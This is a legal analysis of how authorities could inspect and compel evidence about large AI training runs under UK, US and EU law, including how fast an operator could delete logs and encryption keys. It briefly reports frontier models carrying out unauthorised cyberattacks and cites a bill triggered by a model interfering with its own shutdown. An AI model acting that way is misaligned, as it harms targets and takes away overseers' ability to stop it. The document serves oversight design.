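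Secrecy is also weaker evidence of a risk of destruction in AI than in a cartel case. Competitors have hardly any lawful reason to hide an agreement on prices, but developers routinely keep their training runs secret from rivals. A court should probably look for signs that the operator concealed information from the authority. If the operator in the running example knowingly under-reported its run, it has already misled the authority once, and it is reasonable to worry that it might destroy its logs. An accurate report that arrived three weeks late would justify much less concern.

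### Private search orders and urgent entry

English courts can also order a search in a dispute between private parties. Lawyers long called this an Anton Piller order, after a German manufacturer that suspected its British agents of passing confidential designs to competitors. In a judgment reported in 1976, the Court of Appeal allowed a search without warning on strict conditions. The claimant must have an extremely strong case on the face of it and face very serious harm. There must also be clear evidence that the defendant has incriminating material, and a real possibility that the defendant will destroy it before both sides can appear in court. Courts now also consider whether the search would do the defendant excessive harm, and an independent solicitor normally supervises the search.

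The order commands the defendant to let the searchers in but does not authorise force. A defendant who refuses risks punishment for contempt of court. An AI developer could already seek such an order against a rival that it accused of stealing its code or weights. The conditions are also a useful comparison for anyone drafting a public power. A private claimant needs far stronger evidence of wrongdoing than the CMA does under section 28, even though only the CMA may force entry.

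In the United States, police may enter without a warrant if they have probable cause and someone is about to destroy the evidence. *Kentucky v. King* (2011) is the leading case on emergencies that the police themselves provoke. Officers following a drug suspect into a block of flats went to the wrong door, where they smelled marijuana. They knocked loudly, announced themselves and heard movement inside. They concluded that the occupants were destroying evidence and kicked the door in.

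Hollis King, who was inside, argued that the police had created the emergency by knocking. The Supreme Court held 8–1 that police may rely on an emergency to enter without a warrant unless they created it by violating, or threatening to violate, the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, warning that officers could now knock, listen and break in instead of asking a judge for a warrant. The Court left open whether the noises amounted to an emergency, and Kentucky's highest court later found that prosecutors had not shown that they did.

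The rule already applies to data centres in criminal cases. If an agency sent an operator a lawful letter about stolen weights and the operator responded by deleting files, the letter would not rule out an urgent entry. But police would find it hard to tell that an emergency existed, since deleting files makes no noise. They would need evidence such as a call from the host's staff reporting that a customer was wiping its disks. Police can sometimes protect evidence in a flat by guarding the door while a colleague asks for a warrant, but this achieves little at a data centre because the operator can delete files remotely.

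### What an operator could delete in seven days

The seven-day notice in Schedule 15 is far longer than an operator would need to destroy most of its records. A full checkpoint of a model the size of Llama 3 takes up roughly 6 terabytes because it includes the training software's working values as well as the weights. Meta's storage system for that model could sustain 2 terabytes a second, so overwriting 100 checkpoints would take about five minutes. The times in the table are estimates for the example run.

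| Record | Time to destroy it | What may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Communication records in a ring buffer | None needed, since new entries overwrite old ones | Very little, unless someone makes a copy |
| Job logs | Seconds to minutes | Backups, or copies at an outside monitoring service |
| 100 checkpoints | Minutes | File names, sizes and dates |
| Encryption keys on the operator's own hardware | Under a second | Data that nobody can read |
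| The host's bills and meter readings | The operator cannot delete them | The whole record |
| 16,000 chips | Days to weeks | Delivery records, empty racks and witnesses |

Encrypted evidence is most vulnerable to destruction through its keys. A key is typically 32 bytes long, and destroying it makes every disk that depends on it unreadable. Some cloud services delay deletion to protect customers from their own mistakes. Amazon's key management service, for instance, normally waits 7 to 30 days before deleting a key that it generated. If an operator scheduled deletion with the minimum wait on the day it received seven days' notice of an inspection, the key would be deleted at about the time the inspectors arrived. An operator that kept its keys on its own hardware could destroy them immediately.

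Even an honest operator can also lose evidence after receiving notice, because the ring buffer keeps overwriting its oldest data. The notice would have to ask the operator to copy the buffer immediately.

If training is still under way, the run also advances by about 4 per cent during the seven days in the example, and by nearly 40 per cent at a site with ten times the capacity.

An authority can use these figures to argue that notice would defeat the purpose of an entry, but they are not enough on their own. Any office worker can delete a file in seconds, so if the ability to delete were enough, the seven-day rule would never apply. The authority should also have evidence about the particular operator, for example that it shortened the time it keeps job logs just after receiving a request for information. If officials only want to count chips, they could give the full notice and lose little.

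Entry can still be slow if the authority skips the notice. The Law Commission found that some police forces had taken three weeks to obtain a search warrant. An authority that expects to need a warrant for a training run should prepare the application before it sends the operator anything.

### Preservation orders and copies held by the host

An authority worried about deletion can seek a preservation order, which is less drastic than entry and requires someone to keep records but not yet hand them over. In the United States, government agencies seeking a court order can require communications and cloud providers to preserve records for 90 days, and can extend this by another 90. The law was not written for training runs but would probably cover a host that rents computing power to the public. It applies only to records that exist when the request arrives, so an agency investigating a run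 in progress would have to keep sending new requests.

Whether a preservation order removes the need for forced entry depends largely on who receives it. An order to the operator relies on the company under suspicion to comply. It may work against a large developer, where deleting the logs would take several engineers, any of whom might report it. It is less likely to work if the penalty for the original breach is much heavier than the one for disobeying the order.

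Cambridge Analytica made a similar offer on 20 March 2018, undertaking not to delete, remove or interfere with the material while the two sides negotiated. The ICO went ahead anyway, and Leonard granted the warrant because the Act provided for entry by consent or under a warrant, and the company had not consented. The company's lawyers also asked whether the ICO should have served a different kind of notice first, but Leonard held that the provision for such notices was not designed for this sort of investigation. A promise to preserve documents might count for more under section 28 of the Competition Act, because a credible promise would weaken the CMA's case if it relied on the risk of destruction.

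An order to the host is usually better. The host seldom has a reason to protect the operator, its customer, from an investigation. If the law forbids the host to tell the operator, it can copy the stored files before the operator learns of the investigation. Once the host has a complete copy, the operator can no longer destroy those records, and the authority can hardly cite the risk of destruction as a reason for forced entry.

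A host's copy is useless if the operator encrypted the files and then destroys the keys. A host that rents out whole servers may be unable to copy their internal disks unnoticed, and a developer that owns its data centre has no separate host. A copy also cannot show whether the racks contain the chips on the inventory. For rented machines, though, an authority should probably approach the host before the operator. If the operator then refuses to supply its keys, the authority can show the judge that refusal, and the host's copy still preserves the files.

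### Partial and delayed access

Operators will probably offer partial or delayed access, such as a selection of logs or a visit in two weeks, more often than they refuse outright. Such an offer does not necessarily prevent a warrant. Leonard held that the ICO could still apply for one even if the occupier agreed to hand over certain items or proposed that a third party carry out the search. He also held that the ICO could abandon voluntary disclosure once it was taking too long, given the public interest in the investigation.

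The statutes differ on partial access. Under Schedule 15, an occupier who lets officials into the building but unreasonably stops them from testing the equipment counts as having refused. An operator that showed inspectors the server hall but denied them a login would therefore be in much the same position as one that refused entry altogether. The test under section 28 is whether the company has produced the documents that the CMA required. If it hands over only five of the six months of job logs required, the missing month can support a warrant.

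Schedule 15 protects an occupier whose refusal is reasonable. An operator might reasonably ask for two hours to let its lawyer arrive, or to save a checkpoint before inspectors disconnect a machine. A host could reasonably decline to open racks that belong to other customers. Two weeks to collect documents may also be reasonable if the records are safe. But if the system deletes its logs after ten days, the same request amounts to a refusal unless the operator first makes a copy. According to the Law Commission, applicants for search warrants in England must disclose facts that count against their application, so the authority would have to tell the judge about any offer the operator had made.

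An operator can more easily justify refusing access when the demand is vague. After Cambridge Analytica collapsed, investors sued its chief executive, Alexander Nix, partly for failing to cooperate with the ICO. A&O Shearman's *English judgment shines light on ICO investigation into Cambridge Analytica* reports that the High Court cleared Nix of breaching his duties as a director and found "good reason to resist a wide ranging search with no clear limits". The judge was deciding whether Nix had breached those duties, not whether the refusal justified a warrant. An operator could still quote the passage against a demand for access to an entire data centre, but would have much more difficulty using it against a request for the job logs and checkpoints of one run over six months.

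## Inspection without suspicion, and United States law on AI developers

Government inspectors routinely visit restaurants, mines and factories without suspecting the owners of anything. A regulator of AI training might want the same power, because a company could hide a large run well enough that nobody would have grounds for suspicion. In the United States, where many of the largest developers are based, the Supreme Court has since 1967 set conditions for routine inspections that vary by type of business. No federal statute yet provides for routine inspections of training runs, so the Court's cases mainly show what inspection powers Congress could enact.

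### Warrants based on a neutral plan

In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a San Francisco tenant had refused to let housing inspectors into his home. The Supreme Court held that the inspectors needed a warrant, but it accepted reasonable standards for choosing buildings, such as their type or the time since the last inspection, as probable cause. It allowed this lower standard because inspectors who check a whole district for faulty wiring cannot have evidence about each apartment in advance. In *See v. City of Seattle*, decided the same day, a warehouse owner had turned away a fire inspector. The Court extended the warrant requirement to the parts of business premises that are closed to the public.

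In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho refused to admit a federal safety inspector. A federal law let such inspectors enter any workplace, but the Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant. In *In re Sealed Search Warrant Application* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas explained that an agency can justify such a warrant with specific evidence of a violation or by showing that the inspection meets reasonable legislative or administrative standards. Neither requires probable cause in the criminal sense. Under the second option, the agency must select the company using a neutral plan, which keeps an official from targeting it out of a grudge.

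The first option could help in the running example, where the operator reported 8 × 10^24 operations but its chip deliveries and power readings fit a run more than ten times as large. Those facts would not support a criminal search, but they might well support an administrative warrant, even if the law punishes a false report only with a fine.

The second option needs no evidence against the operator. Suppose a law required companies to register every site with more than 10,000 AI chips, and 40 sites registered. The agency could draw ten of them by lot each year, giving each site a 25 per cent chance of a visit that year, and show the judge the list and the method. If the visits came at random times, the chance of a visit during the six-month example run would be about 12 per cent. At a site with ten times the capacity, which would finish the run in 18 days, it would be about 1 per cent.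 Random visits would therefore work mainly as audits of past runs, and the law would have to require operators to keep their job logs for a year or more.

Either kind of warrant requires an inspection power that a legislature has already granted. Workplace safety inspectors can enter a data centre to look for electrical hazards, as they can any other private workplace. They could not use the visit to examine training logs, and no other federal agency has a general power to examine them.

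### Inspections without a warrant

For a few industries, the Supreme Court does not require a warrant. *New York v. Burger* (1987) began when police officers visited a Brooklyn junkyard that dismantled cars. They asked the owner for his licence and his record of vehicles, and he had neither. They then checked identification numbers in the yard and found stolen vehicles. A state law allowed such inspections, and the Court upheld it because junkyards were a closely regulated industry. In such an industry, an inspection without a warrant is lawful on three conditions:

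1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work.
3. The statute is an adequate substitute for a warrant. It must tell owners that they face regular inspections for a defined purpose, and it must limit when, where and what officials may inspect.

An inspection of AI chips could look much like the one in *Burger*, with officials checking serial numbers against a list of stolen or smuggled goods. But the three conditions matter only if a court first accepts that the industry is closely regulated, and the Supreme Court has made that difficult to show.

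In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a city ordinance that required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand. A hotel owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The Court observed that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. Hotels needed licences and had to meet hygiene rules, but if that were enough to make an industry closely regulated, hardly any business would fall outside the category.

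An ordinary business must therefore be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before it faces a penalty for refusing. This need not slow officials down much. They can issue a subpoena, a formal demand for records, without probable cause, and a hearing takes place only if the owner objects. If the police fear that the hotel will alter the register in the meantime, they can guard the register. A guard could not protect job logs that an operator can delete remotely, so officials would need a preservation order to the host instead.

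### Whether AI training is closely regulated

The best argument for treating AI training as closely regulated is that it is dangerous. In *Patel*, the Court stressed that running a hotel does not inherently pose a clear and significant risk to public welfare. Leaders of AI companies have said that their own work does pose such a risk. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. It also notes that the most capable AI models, called frontier models, have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

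An industry does not have to be old to qualify for warrantless inspection. *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) upheld warrantless inspections of mines. The Court reasoned that if only the length of regulation counted, a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never qualify. The mining law is also a useful model for AI. It set a minimum number of inspections a year for every mine, which left officials little choice about whom to visit. If a mine refused entry, officials had to go to court.

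The main argument against inspection without suspicion is that an industry must be closely regulated to qualify, and being dangerous is not enough. A few states currently require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, while the federal government relies on voluntary promises. These are fewer rules than hotels in Los Angeles faced. Companies that host training runs are even further from being closely regulated. Their chips might train a language model one month and analyse hospital scans the next, and people who rent out computers don't enter the business expecting inspections, as gun dealers do.

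AI training would also struggle to meet the second *Burger* condition. Surprise seems essential because an operator can destroy most records of a training run in minutes, but an agency can preserve that surprise by applying for a warrant without telling the company. The application takes a few hours of preparation and some of a judge's time.

As the law stands in December 2026, a court would almost certainly refuse to treat AI training as a closely regulated industry. A statute that licensed large developers and set a timetable of inspections would make a court more likely to do so, though probably not for the developers' hosts. Even then, Congress would do better to require a warrant, because the programme would otherwise depend on persuading the Supreme Court to recognise a fifth closely regulated industry, and the Court seems to want to keep that list short.

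### Inspections that are really criminal searches

Because administrative warrants are easier to get, officials may be tempted to use them in criminal investigations. In the Texas case, for example, the federal government asked for an administrative warrant so that immigration agents could enter a business, including any locked rooms, to find people who were in the country unlawfully. The agents also wanted to investigate whether the business made a practice of employing such people.

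Magistrate Judge Andrew Edison of the Texas court refused the warrant on 27 May 2025 for three reasons. First, the search was inherently criminal, because the owners could face criminal penalties for employing unauthorised workers. Second, the government was looking for people, and the federal rules of criminal procedure already provide a warrant for that. Third, although the government had identified particular suspects, the warrant would have let agents search the whole building for anyone they thought might be there unlawfully.

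The government had relied on a 1981 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which allowed a similar warrant for a restaurant. Edison pointed out that employers faced no penalty in 1981. Congress created civil and criminal penalties in 1986, so such a warrant would now let officials search a possible criminal defendant's property on weaker grounds than criminal law requires.

The ruling does not bind other judges, and the government remained free to apply again. Following its first reason strictly would also threaten many ordinary inspections. The workplace safety law in *Barlow's* makes it a crime to cause a worker's death by wilfully breaking a safety rule, yet the Supreme Court accepted administrative warrants under it. In *Burger*, the inspectors were police officers and the owner later faced criminal charges.

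A more workable test is what officials already know and hope to find. If an agency picks a data centre at random and counts its chips, it is conducting an inspection, even if it discovers smuggled ones. If it already has a suspect and a list of stolen serial numbers, it should ask for a criminal warrant. In either case, a warrant for "all servers" in a shared building would invite Edison's third objection, so the application should name the clusters and the period.

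### Records held by cloud providers

An authority can obtain some evidence about a run from the host without entering the building. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, examines how far the Constitution allows this. One of its main examples is a rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. The rule would have required American cloud providers to report the names, addresses and payment details of foreign customers who trained large models that could aid cyberattacks. The Trump administration revoked the executive order behind the proposal in 2025.

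Lu's argument depends on the difference between how much computing a customer uses and what the customer computes. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to dialled telephone numbers in 1979. Lu concludes that it probably also covers usage records, so in the example an authority could obtain the host's bill for 69 million chip-hours without a warrant.

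Training data and model files that the customer has encrypted are different, because the customer may hold the only key. Lu compares encryption to a locked container, which courts protect. The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encrypting a message is more like writing it in a foreign language, which has never created a right to privacy. Commentators have replied that nobody can guess a key the way anyone can learn a language. Lu adds that the Supreme Court has since protected the contents of mobile phones and records of their location. Courts have not yet settled the question for cloud data.

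The Fourth Amendment does not stop a private company from searching its customers' files, unless it does so mainly to help the government. Appeals courts have allowed internet companies to scan voluntarily for images of child abuse and then report them, as the law requires. Lu argues by analogy that the government could make providers report training runs they already know about. But a duty to search customers' data for dangerous models could turn providers into government agents, whose searches would have to meet constitutional standards.

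Lu's other objections rest on the First Amendment, which protects free speech and limits the government's power to make people speak. Providers would probably have to disclose plain facts such as chip-hours. A duty to judge whether a model could serve malicious purposes would require them to give an opinion, and courts might review that duty more strictly. Lu also argues that forcing providers to build a tool for decrypting customers' data would be compelled speech, since code can express ideas and the tool would contradict the providers' privacy promises.

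The decryption argument is the weakest part of the note. The court that issued the best-known ruling that code is speech later withdrew it, and many courts protect only code that expresses something. When Apple and the FBI fought over a locked phone in 2016, the FBI got into it by other means before the court resolved the question. Lu also argues against a general backdoor into all customers' data, whereas an order requiring one operator to unlock its own disks for one run would be much easier to defend.

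Lu recommends limiting reports to usage figures, and accepts that regulators would learn less. If those figures contradict the operator's declaration, they could still provide specific evidence to support a warrant to examine the encrypted files. Lu's note does not discuss closely regulated industries, in which companies can expect less privacy.

### Current state and federal law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers must also report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective in 2027, imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for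 reporting incidents. Both laws require developers to provide information, but neither appears to give officials a power of entry. Even if an incident report contained strong evidence of a breach, the state would have no inspection power to enforce with an administrative warrant.

Export control law goes further, but it covers chips, not training. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department inspect the records of companies subject to it and check on goods after shipment. American officials have no right to force their way into a data centre abroad, so the checks described earlier depend on cooperation. A foreign company that blocks a check risks losing access to American technology.

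Congress may soon tighten these controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add stricter ones to the annual defence bill, amid allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, helped supply restricted chips to China.

### Voluntary agreements

The federal government otherwise relies on agreements with the developers. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order in June then invited developers to submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. The resulting framework is voluntary, and the administration does not plan to publish it. As a result, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026)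 notes, outsiders do not know which models the framework covers.

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists as internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor and a committee of the board. The controls apply during training as well as after release. But the companies choose the auditor, which reports to the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing.

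Trump called the tech firms' accord on AI development "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord gives officials no power of entry and does not require companies to hand anything over, and a company that turned the committee away would break no law.

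Leading AI companies have also proposed a stronger form of self-regulation, an industry body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. The Treasury Secretary has discussed the idea with them. FINRA can inspect its members' books as a condition of membership. A similar body for AI could require developers to agree in advance to visits to their training sites, and could expel any that refused. The threat of expulsion would be effective only if the law or customers gave developers a reason to be members.

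### Bills in Congress

Several bills would replace these promises with legal duties. None had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

The oldest bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden some state AI laws for three years. On 23 July they introduced a revised version of the draft's core provisions on frontier models as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has replaced the draft as the main proposal. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI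 Kill Switch Act* (2026) the same day. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes two further bills that Senator Mark Warner announced on 21 July.

| Bill | Power of entry | Duty to hand over material |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | None | Code, training data and weights, if the Department of Energy asks |
| FRONTIER Act | None for officials, but private auditors get access | Audit reports and, from the largest developers, the material behind them |
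| AI Kill Switch Act | On-site inspection to check that a company has obeyed a shutdown order | Documents, under subpoena |
| Secure AI Act (Warner) | None | Weights and software, to the National Security Agency before release |
| Data Center Act (Warner) | None | Electricity and water figures |

The AI Risk Evaluation Act would give officials the most access to a developer's files, including model weights and training data. A developer could not release an advanced model without taking part in a federal testing programme, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day for breaking the rules. Officials with these files would have less need to visit, but they would still depend on the developer to send the right ones and could not check them against the machines. *Patel* suggests that the developer must have a chance to contest a demand before the fines begin.

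### Private auditors under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act relies on private auditors and gives officials no power of entry or subpoena. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an independent audit every year. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending would also need continuous assessment by an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

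These assessors would have a right to see the developer's records and systems and speak to its staff. For the annual audit, the developer could insist that they read sensitive material on its premises and take no copies. Officials could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident, and could demand the unredacted report with its supporting material. A developer that obstructed the licensed assessors would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

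The Fourth Amendment may still apply to this arrangement. The government would license the assessors, compel the developer to admit them and collect their evidence on request. Under the case law that Lu describes, that much official direction could make the assessors government agents. The developer could then argue that it has no proper chance of review before it complies. Officials would have to sue to collect the penalty, so a judge would eventually hear the objection, but the penalty could grow every day until then. Congress could largely solve this problem by suspending the penalty while a court considers the objection.

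The bill's definition of a frontier model is another weakness. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. The example run uses exactly that many, so any further training would bring the model within the definition. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations and would fall outside it, according to the disclosure by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it, even though developers are learning to build more capable models with less computation.

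The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days, and later ones up to 90 days each. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison. But the bill gives officials no power to enter a data centre and check whether the chips have stopped. If Congress added that power, a visit to catch a wilful violation might require a criminal warrant under the Texas court's reasoning, because the violation could lead to prison.

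Under the bill, federal officials could limit a model's development because of such a risk only through these orders. If inspectors entered under another law and sealed the servers for that reason, the developer could challenge the seal as an unauthorised suspension.

### Entry under the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act is the only one of these bills that mentions on-site inspection. It would apply after a serious incident, such as a model interfering with its own shutdown. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency, could order the company to shut the model down. The company would have to preserve the weights and confirm that it had obeyed. The agency would then verify this by "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review".

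The bill does not mention warrants or what happens if the company refuses entry. Under *Barlow's*, officials would need a warrant if the company objected, unless the situation was urgent enough to excuse one. They could probably get one easily, because the bill requires verification every time a company confirms a shutdown, which leaves officials no choice about whom to check. *Burger* would almost certainly not allow them to enter without a warrant, since the bill sets no limits on the time, place or scope of an inspection.

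The duty to verify begins only when the company confirms that it has obeyed, so a company that ignored the order and confirmed nothing would not trigger the inspection clause. The agency could still issue subpoenas and impose penalties of up to $20 million a day, and the Attorney General could sue. The bill also lets the agency "conduct an investigation", but that phrase is probably too vague to authorise forced entry. In a better draft, the inspection power would begin when the agency issues the order.

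The bill would cover few training runs. It applies to systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices. The example run, at 69 million chip-hours, would exceed that threshold if an hour on one chip cost more than about $1.45. But the company must also sell access to the system and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, unless the agency changes the definition. A company still training its first model would have no such income. The bill's powers mainly concern models already in use, so inspectors who found a new training run while checking a shutdown would have no order covering it.

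### Senator Warner's bills

Warner's Secure AI Act would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. According to King & Spalding, the developer would have to supply the weights and the software needed to run the model, or pay at least $100,000 a day while the model remained available without the NSA's guidance. The NSA could suggest improvements but not block the release. Because the duty is tied to release, it would not let officials inspect a training run in progress, and it might never apply to a model that the developer kept for its own use.

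The Data Center Act would require sites with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more to publish their electricity and water use, whether or not they work on AI. The example site, at roughly 20 megawatts, would be exempt. Officials could use the figures to draw up a neutral inspection plan for larger sites, for instance by selecting them by size, but they would learn little about an individual run from annual totals.

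### Prospects and the role of the states

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for binding rules on frontier developers. But Trump remains president and has resisted measures that might hold the industry back, so the law firm considers the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain.

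The states may act sooner if Congress lets them. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California and New York laws among the Act's targets. The ban would extend to any requirement to open models, weights or training data to outsiders assessing catastrophic risk, so it would probably rule out a state inspection power with that purpose.

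In November, Trahan's office released a summary of a revised version that would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was still not public by the end of the month. Under that version, California could let its officials inspect large training runs even if Congress chose to rely on private auditors. The Fourth Amendment also binds the states, so in most cases the officials would still need a warrant or the operator's consent.

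## Inspection powers in the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act

The European Union and South Korea have each given an AI regulator the power to enter a company's premises, but the United States has not yet done so. The European power is more detailed, but it applies to AI systems and not directly to models. Under the AI Act, a large training run produces a general-purpose model, and an AI system is a product built on a model, such as a chatbot. The EU's AI Office can demand a model's weights and source code, but it probably has no right to enter the building where a developer is training the model.

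### Companies and breaches within Article 75a

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the power of entry to the AI Act in Article 75a. The AI Office has been able to use it since August 2026, but only for systems it supervises. These are mainly systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose provider or another company in the same group also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office also supervises AI systems within the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU has designated under a separate law. National authorities supervise most other systems, as well as some that use the provider's or group's own model for sensitive purposes, such as critical infrastructure or the courts.

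Most large developers that sell a chatbot in Europe therefore fall within Article 75a. It is less clear which breaches would allow the AI Office to inspect them. Failure to report a large training run does not seem to be one of them. The inspection power serves only the tasks in the same section of the Act, which concern duties relating to AI systems, while the duty to report a large run concerns models and has its own enforcement rules. However, the article also lets the AI Office investigate "non-compliance with this Regulation" by the provider of such a system. Taken alone, those words would cover a missing report if the company also sells a chatbot. No court has yet decided which reading is correct.

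A breach of the rules on systems could still lead inspectors to training records. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned the sale of systems that foreseeably generate sexual images of real people without their consent and lack reasonable safeguards. The amendment's preamble lists data cleaning and refusal training among the possible safeguards. If a developer claimed to have removed such images from its training data, inspectors might need the training run's records to check the claim.

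The duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, will give the AI Office more reasons to look at training once they apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. Article 74 lets authorities examine the data used to train such a system. They can examine its source code only if documents and tests have proved insufficient, which is a form of the necessity condition.

Inspectors might also come across an unreported training run while checking a chatbot. Article 75a of the EU AI Act limits the use of what they collect to "the purpose of this Regulation", and the same regulation sets the duties on models. The AI Office could therefore probably use the job logs in a case about the model, which would give it more freedom than competition inspectors have. It would still be unwise to use a chatbot inspection as a pretext for getting the training logs, since the EU courts annulled two of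 the Deutsche Bahn inspections over a similar tactic.

### An inspection under Article 75a, step by step

Article 75a sets no minimum level of suspicion for inspections before the AI Office opens a formal investigation. The EU courts would probably apply the requirement from competition cases that the authority have sufficiently serious indications of a breach. The amendment's preamble supports this by requiring the AI Office to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

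The AI Office can act on its own initiative or after a complaint. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the reporting tools that the Office launched in August. The general complaints tool requires users to identify themselves and does not accept complaints about the duties on models. A separate whistleblower channel accepts anonymous reports on models and systems, and lets officials ask follow-up questions. The engineer in the running example, who knows that training never stopped, would need the whistleblower channel.

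A national authority can also ask the AI Office to look into a company. The authority must describe the facts and give well-founded reasons for its suspicion, and the AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. The example run takes about six months, so a four-month wait would cover most of it. At a site with ten times the capacity, the run would end more than three months before the AI Office's deadline.

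Before an inspection, the AI Office must inform the authority of the country where the company or its legal representative is based, but it does not have to warn the company. Article 75a builds on the EU's 2019 regulation on product safety checks, which expressly allows unannounced visits. The inspectors must tell the company the subject and purpose of the inspection, the possible fines, and its right to challenge the decision in the Court of Justice.

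The AI Office may enter only the company's business premises, land and property in the EU. There, officials may question staff, seal rooms, and examine and copy records, including job logs and checkpoints. They cannot enter private homes, which competition inspectors may search with a judge's approval. If an engineer took the weights home on a portable drive, the AI Office would have to leave the search to another authority, such as the police in a theft case.

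The AI Office has two further powers that do not require a visit. It can order a company to give it access to an AI system and explain how the system works. It can also order the company to keep any data and documents the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. This amounts to a preservation order, which the Office could issue before deciding whether to inspect.

If the AI Office expects to need police help, it can apply in advance for any court authorization that national law requires. Inspectors who are refused entry then do not have to wait for authorization, so the operator has less time to delete its logs. The judge checks only that the planned coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask for a detailed account of the grounds for suspicion, the seriousness of the breach and the company's part in it, but may not demand the case file.

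These limits largely copy the ruling in *Roquette Frères* and leave judges with the same difficulty in assessing claims about chip use. The AI Office may appoint outside experts to help it, but Article 75a does not provide any for the judge. A technical annex explaining what the records should show, and what innocent explanations the AI Office had considered, would help the judge assess the application instead of approving it on trust.

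### Demands for weights, source code and infrastructure

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can require providers of general-purpose models to supply the documentation they have to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of national representatives. It can do this to check compliance if the information the provider supplied was insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, which the Act defines as risks that come from the most capable models and could spread widely. An evaluation for systemic risks does not require an earlier request for information.

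The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) details how the Commission can access AI models. A formal decision can require access to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can also let evaluators inspect and change the system's internal state while they interact with it. The Commission can ask for at least as much access as the provider's own employees have, and set minimum connection speeds so that the provider cannot hinder the tests. It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing.

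Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also allows interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including an order to keep a model off the market. The regulation does not mention an order to stop training. Its wording could be read to allow one, but a developer could argue that a procedural regulation cannot create a power that the Act does not grant.

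The phrase about hosting infrastructure probably does not allow officials to visit a data centre. Article 92 provides for access to a model through "technical means and tools", and the implementing regulation cannot give the Commission more power than the Act does. Neither text mentions premises, police assistance or a judge's permission, all of which Article 75a covers. The EU's legislators added on-site inspection powers for systems in July 2026 and could have done the same for models.

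A developer could offer a tour of its server halls as part of an evaluation, and the Commission could arguably demand the same access as employees who can enter those halls. But if the developer refused, officials would have no power to force their way in and would have to ask for a fine instead.

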